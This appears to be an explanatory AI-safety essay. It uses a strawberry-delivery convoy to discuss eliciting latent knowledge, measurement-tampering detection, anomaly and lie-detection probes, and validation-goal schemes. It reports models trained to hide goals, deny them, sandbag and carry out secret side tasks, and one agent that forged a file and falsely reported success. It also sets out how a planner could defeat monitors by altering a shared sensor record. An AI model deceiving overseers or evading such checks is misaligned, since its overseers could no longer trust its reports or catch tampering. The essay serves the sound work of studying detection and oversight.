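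The text dataset is more contrived. A model rewrites a text according to a list of conditional instructions. If the text meets the last condition, the model adds joy, predictions and a film reference. Other instructions can add similar features, so all three measurements may be positive even if the text doesn't meet the last condition. In the function dataset, the fakes are incorrect programs that pass the tests without anyone interfering with them. For example, an adding function that doubles its first number passes if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

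### Learning from failed tampering

Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements from each text, which gave them a small version of the predictor in the strawberry problem. Most of their detectors add a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text. They scored each detector by its *AUROC*, which here is the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

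Their most successful method uses examples of partly failed tampering. If the scale registers a strawberry but the camera shows an empty plate, somebody has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish such inconsistent cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases in which every measurement was positive. They hoped that successful tampering would resemble partly failed tampering inside the predictor.

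They also tried several other methods:

- A "dirtiness" probe learns to distinguish positive trusted cases from positive untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes will look stranger than unusual successes.
- Another method removes the direction in the activations that indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then trains a probe on the trusted data.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out the untrusted cases in which they are.
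- The simplest baselines train on the trusted data alone, or on all the measurements as if they were correct.

The probe for failed tampering originally scored 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran it in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* and got 0.985 and 0.961. They suspected that the difference came from random variation in how the predictor was trained.

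A detector trained with the true labels was nearly perfect on the stories, and none of the 2023 methods came close. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the diamonds. In their results section, they write that every method fell well short of the true-label detector, but in their summary table they list four that came close. On the text dataset, the probe for failed tampering beat the baselines but not the true-label detector. On the functions, nothing beat the simplest baselines.

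One likely reason is that neither of the last two datasets contains failed tampering that leaves strong evidence. The predictor was also much weaker on the functions, with an AUROC of 0.77 for predicting individual measurements, compared with 0.97 on the diamonds. A detector can't extract information that the predictor never computed.

The diamond results held up when the researchers added types of action the detectors hadn't seen in training. They also held up when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters. This second result is less encouraging because it suggests the models relied mostly on patterns in the data rather than on what they already knew about code.

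The best probe failed on one variation of the stories, in which the researchers added a note to each story stating whether the auditor's measurements would be inconsistent and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe could then learn to detect "the auditor will find evidence" instead of "somebody tampered", and so miss successful tampering, where the auditor finds no evidence. Retraining the whole model instead of adding a probe worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.9 and 0.95.

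Daniels and colleagues developed ACE, a method that doesn't need examples of failed tampering. It trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted data but disagree confidently about some of the untrusted cases. One classifier should then follow the measurements and the other the truth. ACE came within 0.01 of the best probe on the diamonds and clearly beat the baselines on the stories, although it used none of the measurements from the untrusted data.

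But ACE needs a preset minimum rate of disagreement between its two classifiers. Daniels and colleagues set it to 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted cases were fakes. Someone judging convoy plans wouldn't know the right figure. If fakes were much rarer than the chosen rate, ACE would push the classifiers to disagree about honest plans as well.

### Alice, Bob and unusual activations

ARC's version of mechanistic anomaly detection should work without examples of tampering. Johnston and colleagues tested a simpler version, which measures how unusual a model's activations are without explaining them. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a question came with a name from an "Alice" group and to follow a faulty rule when the name came from a "Bob" group. The detector had to distinguish between the two kinds of answer.

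The trusted data contained only easy questions with four of the Alice names. The test used hard questions with different names from both groups. This mattered because in an earlier version with only one name per group, a detector could succeed just by recognising that the name wasn't Alice. Adding more names made most tasks harder, and some much harder.

The researchers tried many kinds of information from inside the models:

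- the activations themselves;
- estimates of how much the final answer would change if they altered parts of the network;
- the effect of similar changes on a probe trained to predict the model's answers;
- features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler components.

They also compared different ways to score how unusual a case was. One is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

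*D*(*x*) = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)),

where *x* is the set of activations for the new case, *μ* is their average on the trusted data, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. A large change counts for little if that activation often changes, and a small one counts for a lot if it is usually steady. Another score, the *local outlier factor*, checks whether a case is more isolated than its nearest neighbours in the trusted data. With the autoencoder, the researchers could also count features that had never been active on trusted cases.

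Some detectors could also use unlabelled test cases. The best of these averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Without the test cases, the best averages were 0.852 and 0.762. The best score varied a great deal between tasks.

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.957 | 0.558* |
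| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.952 | 0.583* |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572* |

\* Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob.

No detector worked across all the models and tasks. The scores with an asterisk don't count against the detectors, since there was nothing unusual to find. But detection was also poor on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama did learn the faulty rules. The population and science tasks also had an accidental flaw, which was that nearly all the correct answers changed from "true" on the easy questions to "false" on the hard ones.

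The good scores also call for caution. They are the best of many attempts, and someone without the answers wouldn't know which detector to choose. On modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like a clock), a Mistral detector scored 0.999 even though the model hadn't properly learned Bob's rule. The detector may have been picking up the change of names rather than a different way of calculating.

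Running several detectors at once would add less protection than it seems. Results from Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the two detectors mostly succeeded and failed together. Methods that alter the network were more independent, but simply combining them with the activations didn't improve the results.

### Reading lies from activations

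Researchers who have examples of lies can train a probe on them instead of looking for anything unusual. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that such probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. The probes were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and more than 90% of the time on versions trained to reason. Some models had nearly a hundred separate directions in their activations that indicated deception, so a probe trained on one kind of lie might miss others.

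In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on lies that came from training rather than from an instruction to lie. They first had to establish that their models were lying, because a model trained to call the sky green might believe it. One of their models correctly used feminine forms when it translated a user's sentence into French. When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender, although it had written in its private reasoning that the user was female.

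The detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on instructed lies. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so chance is 0.5. On the 13 models with trained lies, two earlier methods fell to 0.50 and 0.52, and a new probe reached 0.65. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the truth.

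Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had set the threshold for an influential 2025 probe. In the original result, the probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. After the correction, it caught 73.2%.

Later in 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI got much better results by training on far more data. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model had good reason to consider false. Most of these lies contradicted something earlier in the same transcript. The researchers then tested whether probes could also catch lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone.

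Seven of their eight test models came from Cooney and colleagues. Each had a hidden goal and denied having it. The probes had to distinguish these denials from true denials of goals the models didn't have, and their AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. On a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics, it was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the transcript included an example of the model doing so. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier balanced accuracies, because AUROC doesn't require a threshold.

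The eighth model promoted a fictional company to business customers but not to free users. When the instructions identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a 2% false-alarm rate. When the instructions identified a free user, it caught only 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free user. If so, the probe is working correctly, but someone who tested the model only with free users would miss the goal.

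The probes didn't always do much better than simply asking the model. One method asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". Across the eight models, this method's typical score was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of the best probes.

The same study tested agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful or unwanted side task while doing ordinary computer work. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's readings for the answers "yes" and "no". The best AUROC was 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a monitor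 based on another model, Kimi K3. The researchers used the test data to set the thresholds for that false-alarm rate, so a threshold chosen beforehand might perform worse.

A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at a low false-alarm rate. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. One agent couldn't forward an unreadable return label, so it wrote its own file, gave it the original name and reported that it had sent the label. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models. Yet at a false-alarm rate of 1% per turn, it caught only 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 56.8% at a rate of 2% and all of them at 5%.

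Those rates apply to each turn, and the agents took about 16 turns per run. If the false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs, and a rate of 5% would flag 56%. The probe also used activations from a different model processing the transcript, so it had no direct access to the original agent's internal state.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

If 1 plan in 1,000 is a fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of honest plans will raise about ten false alarms for each fake. Among 100,000 plans, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes and flag 999 of the 99,900 honest plans.

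As with the robot's success detector, the result depends on how common failures are. Here only 8.7% of the flagged plans are fake. With the same detector, that share would be 91% if 10% of all the plans were fake, as in the untrusted diamond data. A detector can therefore look very reliable on a benchmark with many fakes and still produce mostly false alarms where fakes are rare.

The next table applies some of the measured rates to the same 100,000 plans. It treats lies as if they were fake plans, so it is only an illustration.

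| Detector | Fakes caught | Honest plans flagged | False alarms per fake caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95 | 999 | 10.5 |
| The 2025 probe, after Cooney and colleagues' correction | 73 | 999 | 13.6 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe, business customers | 94 | 1,998 | 21.3 |
| The same probe, free users | 2 | 1,998 | 999 |

The detector in the example would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1% to raise only one false alarm per fake caught. Confirming such a low rate takes thousands of honest cases. Even a detector that raised no false alarms in 300 honest cases could plausibly have a true rate as high as 1%. Zhang and colleagues' test included only 295 runs without false claims.

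People also have to set the threshold without knowing which plans are fake. For the diamonds, Roger and colleagues treated the scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for real successes and one for fakes, and chose a threshold that should miss 5% of the fakes. It missed 3.8% with one probe and 3.5% with another. This method works when there are enough fakes to form a visible second group, which is unlikely if only one plan in 1,000 is fake.

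How much a false alarm matters depends on what people do next. A developer training a model can throw away 1% of the honest examples with little effect. Johnston and colleagues likewise thought their methods might suit low-stakes uses. But if people have to investigate every flagged plan, and each plan contains 40,000 orders, even ten false alarms per fake would take years to read.

### Would a detector work on the convoy?

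People could reject every flagged campaign without reading it and ask the planner for another. False alarms would then do little harm, unless the detector flagged every campaign unusual enough to get through the war. Missed fakes would be a greater danger than false alarms.

A planner that kept searching would soon find fakes that the detector misses, as in the example with a million plans. If the detector caught 95% of fakes independently, at least one of 14 different fakes would get through about half the time, and at least one of 100 more than 99% of the time. In practice the misses probably wouldn't be independent, because once the planner found a kind of fake that the detector didn't recognise, it could use the same method again.

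If developers trained the planner on the detector's verdicts, it might learn to produce fakes that pass, like the robot that learned a misleading pose. The tampering datasets can't show how likely this is, because Roger and colleagues wrote the fakes in advance and never rewarded a model for evading detection. Cooney and colleagues didn't train models against their detectors either, and left that for later work.

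The best probe from 2023 learns from failed tampering, and a very capable planner might leave few failures to learn from. Training the probe on a weaker planner's clumsy swaps, as in ARC's first idea for training a reporter, might not teach it to recognise a careful swap. A predictor that helps choose plans by their chance of approval would also do better if it worked out what the judge will notice. That kind of information misled the probe when Roger and colleagues added it to the stories.

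Some kinds of detection may be easier on more capable models. On instructed lies, all the detectors Cooney and colleagues tested tended to do better on more capable models, and most of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes improved with model size. But Johnston and colleagues' anomaly detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable of their two models.

The story dataset is the closest of these tests to the convoy, since the detector reads a plan before anyone carries it out. The detector scored 0.961, so it can often tell a plan to deceive the auditor from one that merely involves hacking or forgery. But the AI in one of the fake stories announces that it will make its overseers believe it has met the goal instead of meeting it. The convoy's planner would have no reason to write anything like that in its orders, and the only sign of the fake might be a swapped label at the depot.

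## What would a satisfactory evaluation have to check?

A detector can score well on a benchmark and still miss a swapped label at the depot. An evaluation of the convoy plan would have to meet six requirements, four from ARC's statement of the problem and two from the situation. First, people have to judge the proposed action before it is carried out. Second, they have to check that an actual strawberry ends up on the plate, since a good picture isn't enough. Third, they have to be able to evaluate an action as complicated as an entire military campaign. Fourth, they have to distinguish it from an equally complicated campaign that delivers a fake nobody would notice. The evaluation also has to work even though the honest campaign is unlike any delivery in the trusted data, and even though the planner searches for plans that people will approve.

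A satisfactory evaluation would therefore have to:

1. judge the plan before anyone carries it out;
2. ask about the object on the plate and not its appearance;
3. stay correct when the plan is too complicated for people to follow;
4. catch fakes that people would never notice;
5. accept honest plans of a new kind;
6. keep working when a planner selects plans because they pass.

An evaluation made in advance has to use probabilities, because even an honest convoy may lose its truck to the enemy. For a plan *a*, it should estimate P(a strawberry | *a*), but a judge who relies on forecast readings gets P(yes | *a*). Both may be 0.6 for an honest plan, but with a good replica the chance of a strawberry is 0 and the chance of a yes may be 0.99. Some plans leave the outcome open, for example by hiring a local agent whose honesty nobody can predict. The evaluation should then give a low probability,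 or people should ask for a plan that doesn't depend on the agent.

The question about the object is usually simple. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that whether a camera shows what is happening in a room is an objective fact about the world. That question makes sense even if nobody knows what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. Strawberries have a few borderline cases, such as a berry that somebody smashed and rebuilt, and people have to settle those before asking the question.

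People could avoid this difficulty by refusing any plan they can't follow. ARC considered this in the same report, but worried that choosing plans by their predicted results, even when people can't understand them, might be a very effective strategy for powerful AI systems. That would give someone a strong incentive to build such a system despite the risk. In the convoy's war, for example, a general who accepts only plans he can follow might lose to an enemy who uses more effective plans that nobody understands.

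The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a fake that nobody could notice. A robber raises a screen in front of the vault's camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes a second to go up at the first attempt, and half as long at each attempt after that. By the tenth, it takes about 1/512 of a second and goes up entirely between two frames. A person watching the video would catch the first nine attempts and miss the tenth, although the robber did almost the same thing each time. One contest entry tried to exploit this by penalising a reporter if its answers changed a lot when the world had changed only a little. The center's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the description, but the new sentence may describe a completely different world.

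A satisfactory evaluation has to accept new kinds of honest plan, because otherwise a judge could avoid approving fakes by rejecting everything. For some purposes, such as catching an AI that turns against its operators, ARC thinks it may be enough to flag an unfamiliar situation and have people take over, but ELK requires a correct answer in the unfamiliar situation itself. A cautious evaluation could still be useful even if it rejected some good plans. ARC notes that an AI could often carry out plans no human understands, as long as the sensors show the diamond for the same reason as before.

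An evaluation's average accuracy is a poor guide because a planner that searches a million plans may choose the one the evaluation gets wrong. The damage depends on how common very large errors are. Thomas, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, treats a plan's score as its true value plus an independent error. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning very large ones are extremely rare, people can safely choose the highest-scoring plan, but if they are heavy-tailed, people shouldn't search too hard. A fake that completely fools the judge produces a very large error, so the convoy looks more like the heavy-tailed case. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that, in a wide range of simulated environments, optimising an imperfect reward beyond a critical point often worsens performance on the true objective. Testers should therefore use plans from a planner that looks for the evaluation's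 weaknesses and searches at least as hard as the real planner will.

### Physical checks on the strawberry

People can examine a strawberry in ways that a camera can't. They can weigh it, taste it, look at its cells, read its DNA or cut it open, which would expose a wax fake.

These tests come after the delivery, when it is too late to choose another plan. The most convincing ones, such as eating the strawberry, also destroy it. Testing a few cells from the stem would do less damage, but a replica with a real stem could pass that test.

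People could instead ask the predictor, before the campaign starts, what each test would show. That would expose many replicas, but Christiano has described a case it would miss, in which an army of tiny machines takes apart the objects in a room and replaces them with imitations that respond correctly to almost any experiment. If somebody broke an egg, the machines would make the sound of cracking and quickly produce a yolk. They could presumably supply juice and seeds for a strawberry. Christiano was looking for any possible case in which physical checks fail, without claiming that this one is likely. He held that whoever proposes a check must show that such a case can't arise.

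Another idea is to have a second AI design an experiment that would reveal tampering. Christiano saw two problems with this. An AI that faked the delivery may also have tampered with the instruments that record the experiment or the equipment that carries it out. The second AI's instructions could also lead somebody to damage a real strawberry and then report that it was fake, so an honest plan would fail the evaluation.

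Length does not reliably tell these cases apart, even though revealing existing tampering might be expected to take fewer steps than tampering from scratch. In Christiano's counterexample, an AI spends 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering that then takes *N* steps to undo. A simple attempt takes 200 steps and can be undone in 10, so a short experiment exposes it. If the AI instead spends 3,100 steps, the tampering takes 300 steps to undo, which is longer than a simple attempt from scratch, so judging by length would make the most thorough tampering look the least suspicious.

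### Ten sensors, and some hidden ones

Suppose ten instruments watch Sally's plate, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking a fake for a strawberry. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong about the same fake is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

This is a reasonable calculation for accidents, such as fog on one lens and a flat battery in one scale. It says very little about a planner that has one method of defeating all ten. The planner might alter the record where all the instruments store their readings, or bribe the person who reads it. If a share *c* of fakes uses such a method, the chance that a random fake passes is

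*c* + (1 − *c*) × 10⁻²⁰.

If *c* is one in a million, this is also about one in a million, which is a hundred trillion times the original figure. A planner that keeps searching will probably find one of these fakes.

| Fakes the planner tries | Chance that one passes, if errors are independent | Chance that one passes, if one fake in a million defeats all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001% |
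| 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁴ | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻¹³ | Over 99.99% |

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal that all ten instruments can fail together. In a test of 10,000 random fakes, each instrument would make about 100 mistakes, as expected, but there would be only a 1% chance of seeing all ten fail on the same fake. Requiring all ten to agree would also reject about 9.6% of real strawberries if each instrument independently missed 1% of them.

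Extra sensors help if they have little in common. Keeping separate records in separate buildings, with different people in charge of each, would rule out some ways of defeating all the sensors at once. But the number of sensors is by itself little evidence that an evaluation is reliable. Lamb made the same point about household alarms in *Home Insecurity*, arguing that covering a home with more sensors doesn't make it more secure.

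People could also hide some of the instruments. They would train the predictor on the ordinary sensors, show the hidden sensors' readings only to the human judge, and hope the judge notices tampering the planner didn't prepare for. Christiano objected that a model could learn to predict the hidden readings too. It might detect the sensors directly, or work out from people's past behaviour where they had probably put them. If it is unsure, it can prepare for a sensor that may not be there. A reporter trained on the judge's answers could then imitate a judge who has seen every reading, which is a better-informed version of the human simulator.

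One person whose proposal Christiano was answering thought this problem was solvable, since people control what data the AI gets. If all the training data predates the new sensors and leaves out what people did to install them, the AI seems unlikely to plan around those particular sensors. This is a good defence against an AI that merely remembers where the cameras are, but a weaker one against an AI that can reason about what careful people do. As someone replied in the same discussion, an AI could hardly know much about human civilisation without knowing that people can build microphones.

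Another proposal was to train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, then ask it about hundreds of imaginary cameras around the plate. But the model would have learned only from sensors that existed. It may treat a description of one that doesn't as a sign that something odd has happened to its data, and its predictions may be strange. Even a correct prediction could mislead, because a planner that disables every camera it finds would have disabled the imaginary one too, and that camera might have shown a strawberry whether or not there was one.

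People could also look for visible tampering among similar plans. Changing a few orders in a campaign that fakes the delivery perfectly might produce a fake that anyone could recognise. Christiano's counterexample is an AI whose first action is to install a device that cuts its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any of those actions would stop the AI before it did any tampering. A military campaign could be fragile for less contrived reasons, since moving one bridge crossing by a day may change everything that happens afterwards.

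### Making tampering harder than delivery

Sensors don't have to be perfect if fooling them is harder than putting the strawberry on the plate. A planner looking for the easiest way to pass the check would then actually do so. Christiano has considered this as a fallback in case nobody can distinguish honest mechanisms from dishonest ones inside an AI.

He gives several reasons to think it could work. People could install many redundant sensors, study how each might fail and pay teams to attack them, possibly with help from AI systems. He finds it hard to imagine a human rebellion in the modern world succeeding without leaving a trace. People would also only have to decide, from a record of actions and readings, whether tampering might have happened, rather than build an instrument that reliably detects it, and they could reject a plan on slight suspicion. Many of the most worrying schemes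 involve building another agent to do the tampering, which close supervision might catch.

His first objection to relying on this is that it depends on what counts as a reading for the predictor. If a reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre, then an AI that eventually gained control of the data centre could rewrite every reading at once, however well people had protected the camera. He is also uneasy about a world in which the most capable AIs would tamper if they could, and only physical force stops them. One mistaken assumption or outside shock might be enough to let them succeed.

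The convoy adds a difficulty because the strawberry has to get past an army, and harder tasks need sensors that are harder to fool.

A reader suggested using cryptography. A security tag inside the diamond would hold a secret and continually prove that it did by answering laser signals in view of a fast camera. To fake the picture, an AI would have to extract the secret or redirect the signals between one frame and the next. Christiano agreed that hardware which destroys its secret when someone disturbs it might protect sensors even against wildly superhuman attackers. He thought the weak point was the tag, because something still has to detect the disturbance before the hardware can react. A strawberry is even harder to protect, because a tag on the crate can prove that the tag reached Sally, but somebody may have taken out the berry on the way.

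Christiano also considered the less demanding goal of making sensors so robust that nobody could fool them by accident. Only a planner looking for ways to tamper would then succeed, and people might be able to recognise that search inside the planner even if they couldn't recognise the result inside the predictor. He thought the main obstacle was recognising the search, since a planner might come up with successful fakes without distinguishing them from honest plans.

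### Asking one sensor to disagree

*Checksum Sensor Alignment*, a short forum post about ARC's diamond, proposes using the AI to find the sensors' weaknesses. Ten sensors monitor the diamond, the AI can hack all ten, and people can give it instructions only in terms of sensor readings. They ask for the simplest series of actions that makes nine sensors agree and one disagree. If the camera disagrees, the AI has tampered with either the camera or the other nine sensors, and tampering with one is probably simpler. People study what it did to the camera, repair the weakness and repeat the process until the AI can no longer hack the sensors.

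This exercise lets people see tampering instead of guessing whether it happened. The AI doesn't need to be honest, as long as it actually chooses the simplest actions. But the shared record that spoils the calculation for ten sensors can spoil this exercise too.

Suppose an AI is asked to make one of ten sensors disagree with the others. Fooling a sensor takes 1 unit of effort, while altering the shared record takes 12 and lets the AI show anything it likes. The AI fools one sensor. People then repair the sensors until each takes 5 units to fool, and ask again. The AI still fools a single sensor, because 5 is less than 12, so nobody learns about the record. But altering the record is now the easiest way to fake a complete delivery, since fooling all ten sensors separately would take 50 units. The exercise exposes the record only when each sensor takes more than 12 units to fool. People who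 stop earlier because the sensors look strong will miss the method a dishonest planner would use.

People who continue long enough would see the record change, provided that they can understand what the AI did. That is easy if it cut a cable, but if it used unfamiliar physics, they again have a plan they can't follow. When the AI finally fails to produce a disagreement, this shows only that it found no way this time. The checksum is a sensible way to find faults in a set of sensors, but it can't show that none are left.

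### Checks withheld from the planner

Researchers training a model usually hold back some of the data as a *validation set*. A model that does well on this data has probably learned something general rather than just memorised the examples. Jeremy Gillen, who used to work on a research team at MIRI, applied the same idea to plans in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (22 January 2025). In his proposal, people describe the outcome they want in more ways than they need, give the planner part of the description, and use the rest, called the *validation goal*, to check the finished plan.

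Gillen's main example is Yudkowsky's copied strawberry. His description covers the copy itself, the plan that makes it, and what should follow from success.

| Part of the description | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| How the copy looks to an ordinary camera from various angles | The planner |
| The approximate chemistry of every 0.01 mm³ | The planner |
| The number, types and locations of the cells | Withheld |
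| No difference outside the room compared with doing nothing | The planner |
| The energy, thinking time or materials the plan uses | The planner |
| No nanoscale machines that can copy themselves | Withheld |
| Roughly how normal the plan looks | The planner |
| The results of experiments comparing the two strawberries | The planner |
| No effect on outside measures such as population, energy use and biomass | Withheld |

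Suppose the planner proposes a coloured gel that has the right chemistry in every tiny cube but contains no cells. The gel meets the chemical part of the description but fails the cell count, which shows that the description has a loophole. Gillen says the people who wrote it should then treat the whole objective as unsafe and rework it. They can't do this indefinitely, because if they keep adjusting the objective until some plan passes, they have in effect trained on the validation goal.

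Gillen assumes that people can state these conditions in the terms of the planner's world model, and he deliberately sets aside the difficulty of doing so. In ARC's version, that difficulty is most of the problem. If people could find out from the predictor how many cells of each type will be on Sally's plate, they could probably also find out whether a strawberry will be there. So a validation goal protects against gaps in people's own description more than against ambiguous sensors.

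They could instead withhold some sensor readings, such as the last truck's fuel use. A plan that keeps the truck at the depot and sends a false film might fail this check, because the planner had no reason to falsify the fuel gauge. A plan that sends a replica would still pass, because the truck really makes the journey.

The first objection in the comments was that people often want clever solutions they didn't expect, and that these differ from loopholes only in whether people like the outcome, not in the plan's structure. A check that blocks loopholes would then also block clever solutions. Gillen replied that a loophole, unlike a clever solution, exploits a gap between the stated goal and the actual one. If the validation goal contains only things people want, a good but unexpected solution will pass.

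The commenter then distinguished conditions that people believe the goal already implies from conditions added because people expect the solution to look a certain way. Adding the first kind does no harm, and withholding some of them is better still, provided that a failure has consequences for whoever wrote the goal. Adding the second kind does exclude surprising solutions. Gillen agreed that his post contained some of both. His simpler example, about fetching a cup of coffee, requires the AI to avoid loud noises, which the user presumably wants. It also requires the AI to use the kettle in the kitchen, which would rule out good coffee from a neighbour's machine. For the convoy, requiring that "the truck takes a road" would be the same mistake as requiring the kettle if the army could use a boat.

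### A planner that knows about the check

Gillen thinks the main flaw is that a clever planner may know a validation step is coming and will then treat it as another obstacle. The withheld conditions give little protection if the planner can guess them. For example, anyone who has read about strawberries would guess that somebody might count the cells.

He proposes building the check into the AI's goal. Let *g* be the goal people wrote down and *h* the statement that they wrote it correctly. The AI's goal is to pursue *g* if *h* is true and to shut down otherwise. To find out whether *h* is true, the AI works out what plan it would make for *g* alone, then tests that plan against the validation goal.

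The AI has a reason to keep the test fair, even if it would prefer *h* to be true. Suppose it thinks *h* has a 70% chance of being true. It scores 1 if it pursues *g* when *h* is true or shuts down when *h* is false, and 0 otherwise. If it pursues *g* without testing, its expected score is 0.7. If it rigs the test to pass, it learns nothing and its expected score is still 0.7. If it runs a fair test that always gives the right answer and obeys the result, it scores 1.

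This works only if the AI treats *h* as a settled fact, like something that happened yesterday. If it believes that passing the test makes *h* true, then rigging the test also earns 1. Gillen admits that specifying the right kind of belief could be very difficult. As a precaution, he would give shutdown a higher score than pursuing *g*, so that an AI that did rig the test would rig it to fail.

Another commenter questioned whether such a goal is coherent, arguing that an AI that thinks it can't influence its own test must hold false or contradictory beliefs. Gillen said this was a misreading, because the AI knows it could interfere but doesn't want to. Patients don't falsify their medical tests for the same reason, which is that the result determines what to do next.

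The commenter then restated the problem in terms of preferences. A useful agent has to prefer some plan A+ to another plan A when both pass. If it can rank every pair of outcomes consistently, it must prefer A+ to shutting down, or shutting down to A, so it may have a reason to influence whether one of the plans passes. The commenter suggested training agents that have no preference between any two outcomes that differ in whether the plan passed. The medical comparison also seemed doubtful, because patients want accurate results for their own health, while an AI would care about accurate results only if it already wanted what people want.

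Gillen answered that outcomes have to include whether *h* was true, because the goal depends on that information and descriptions like "achieved *g*" or "shut down" leave it out. With it included, the 70% example contains no contradiction, and the AI has its own reason to find out whether *h* is true. So the goal seems coherent, but that doesn't mean anyone can give it to an AI. Gillen says that people would first have to understand the AI's algorithm well enough to modify it.

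The scheme also requires the AI to make its trial plan for *g* without any hint that a test will follow. Gillen thinks this is feasible because AIs often simulate other agents, as game-playing AIs do when they predict their opponents' moves. But current models often recognise tests from small clues, so the assumption looks fragile.

### Five plans for Sally's plate

In all five of the plans below, the forecast film shows a strawberry and the forecast weight is right.

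| Plan | On the plate | Requirement it tests most | How a check could go wrong | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest delivery | The original strawberry | Staying correct when the plan is complicated | People reject it because they can't follow 40,000 orders | Accept |
| Honest delivery with decoys | The original strawberry | Accepting honest plans of a new kind | A search for replicas and false logs flags those meant for the enemy | Accept |
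| Substitution | A replica | Asking about the object and catching unnoticed fakes | The camera and scale respond correctly to the replica | Reject |
| Sensor tampering | Nothing | Working when plans are selected to pass | Ten sensors agree because the planner altered one record | Reject |
| Building a strawberry cell by cell | A manufactured strawberry | Asking about the object | A check on normal origins rejects it, and a check on its cells accepts it | Depends on which strawberry people asked for |

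Whether a manufactured strawberry should pass depends on which problem the evaluation is for. Yudkowsky's duplication task requires a manufactured strawberry, because an AI can hardly find two in a field that match cell for cell. ARC's proposal for mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a strawberry's properties occur together for the normal reason. It would reject the manufactured strawberry because a machine put those properties together, even if the AI had done exactly what Yudkowsky asked.

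ARC at first thought that rejecting a perfect replica was a bug in its approach, then decided it was the right behaviour. A machine could copy some of a strawberry's properties and leave out others, so properties that usually occur together may not do so in a replica. Looking and smelling right would show only that the machine had copied the berry's look and smell. ARC also draws a comparison with a person who asks an AI to move them from one place to another, and who wouldn't accept being killed and replaced by a perfect copy at the destination.

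The comparison is persuasive about people, but most of us don't feel that way about fruit. An accurate copy is enough if Sally is hungry. But if she wants the last surviving strawberry because it is the last, no copy will do, even if the army loses the original at the depot. Gillen's description would miss this difference because it covers the berry's appearance, chemistry and cells but not where it came from.

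People who want a copy could instead ask whether the cells match because the machine measured the original and built the copy from those measurements. They would need trusted examples of accurate copying, perhaps starting with pieces of tissue small enough to examine cell by cell. ARC thinks that, with more work, its approach could define a match at the cellular level. The evaluation would then pass an AI that built the matching cells and fail one that only tampered with the microscope.
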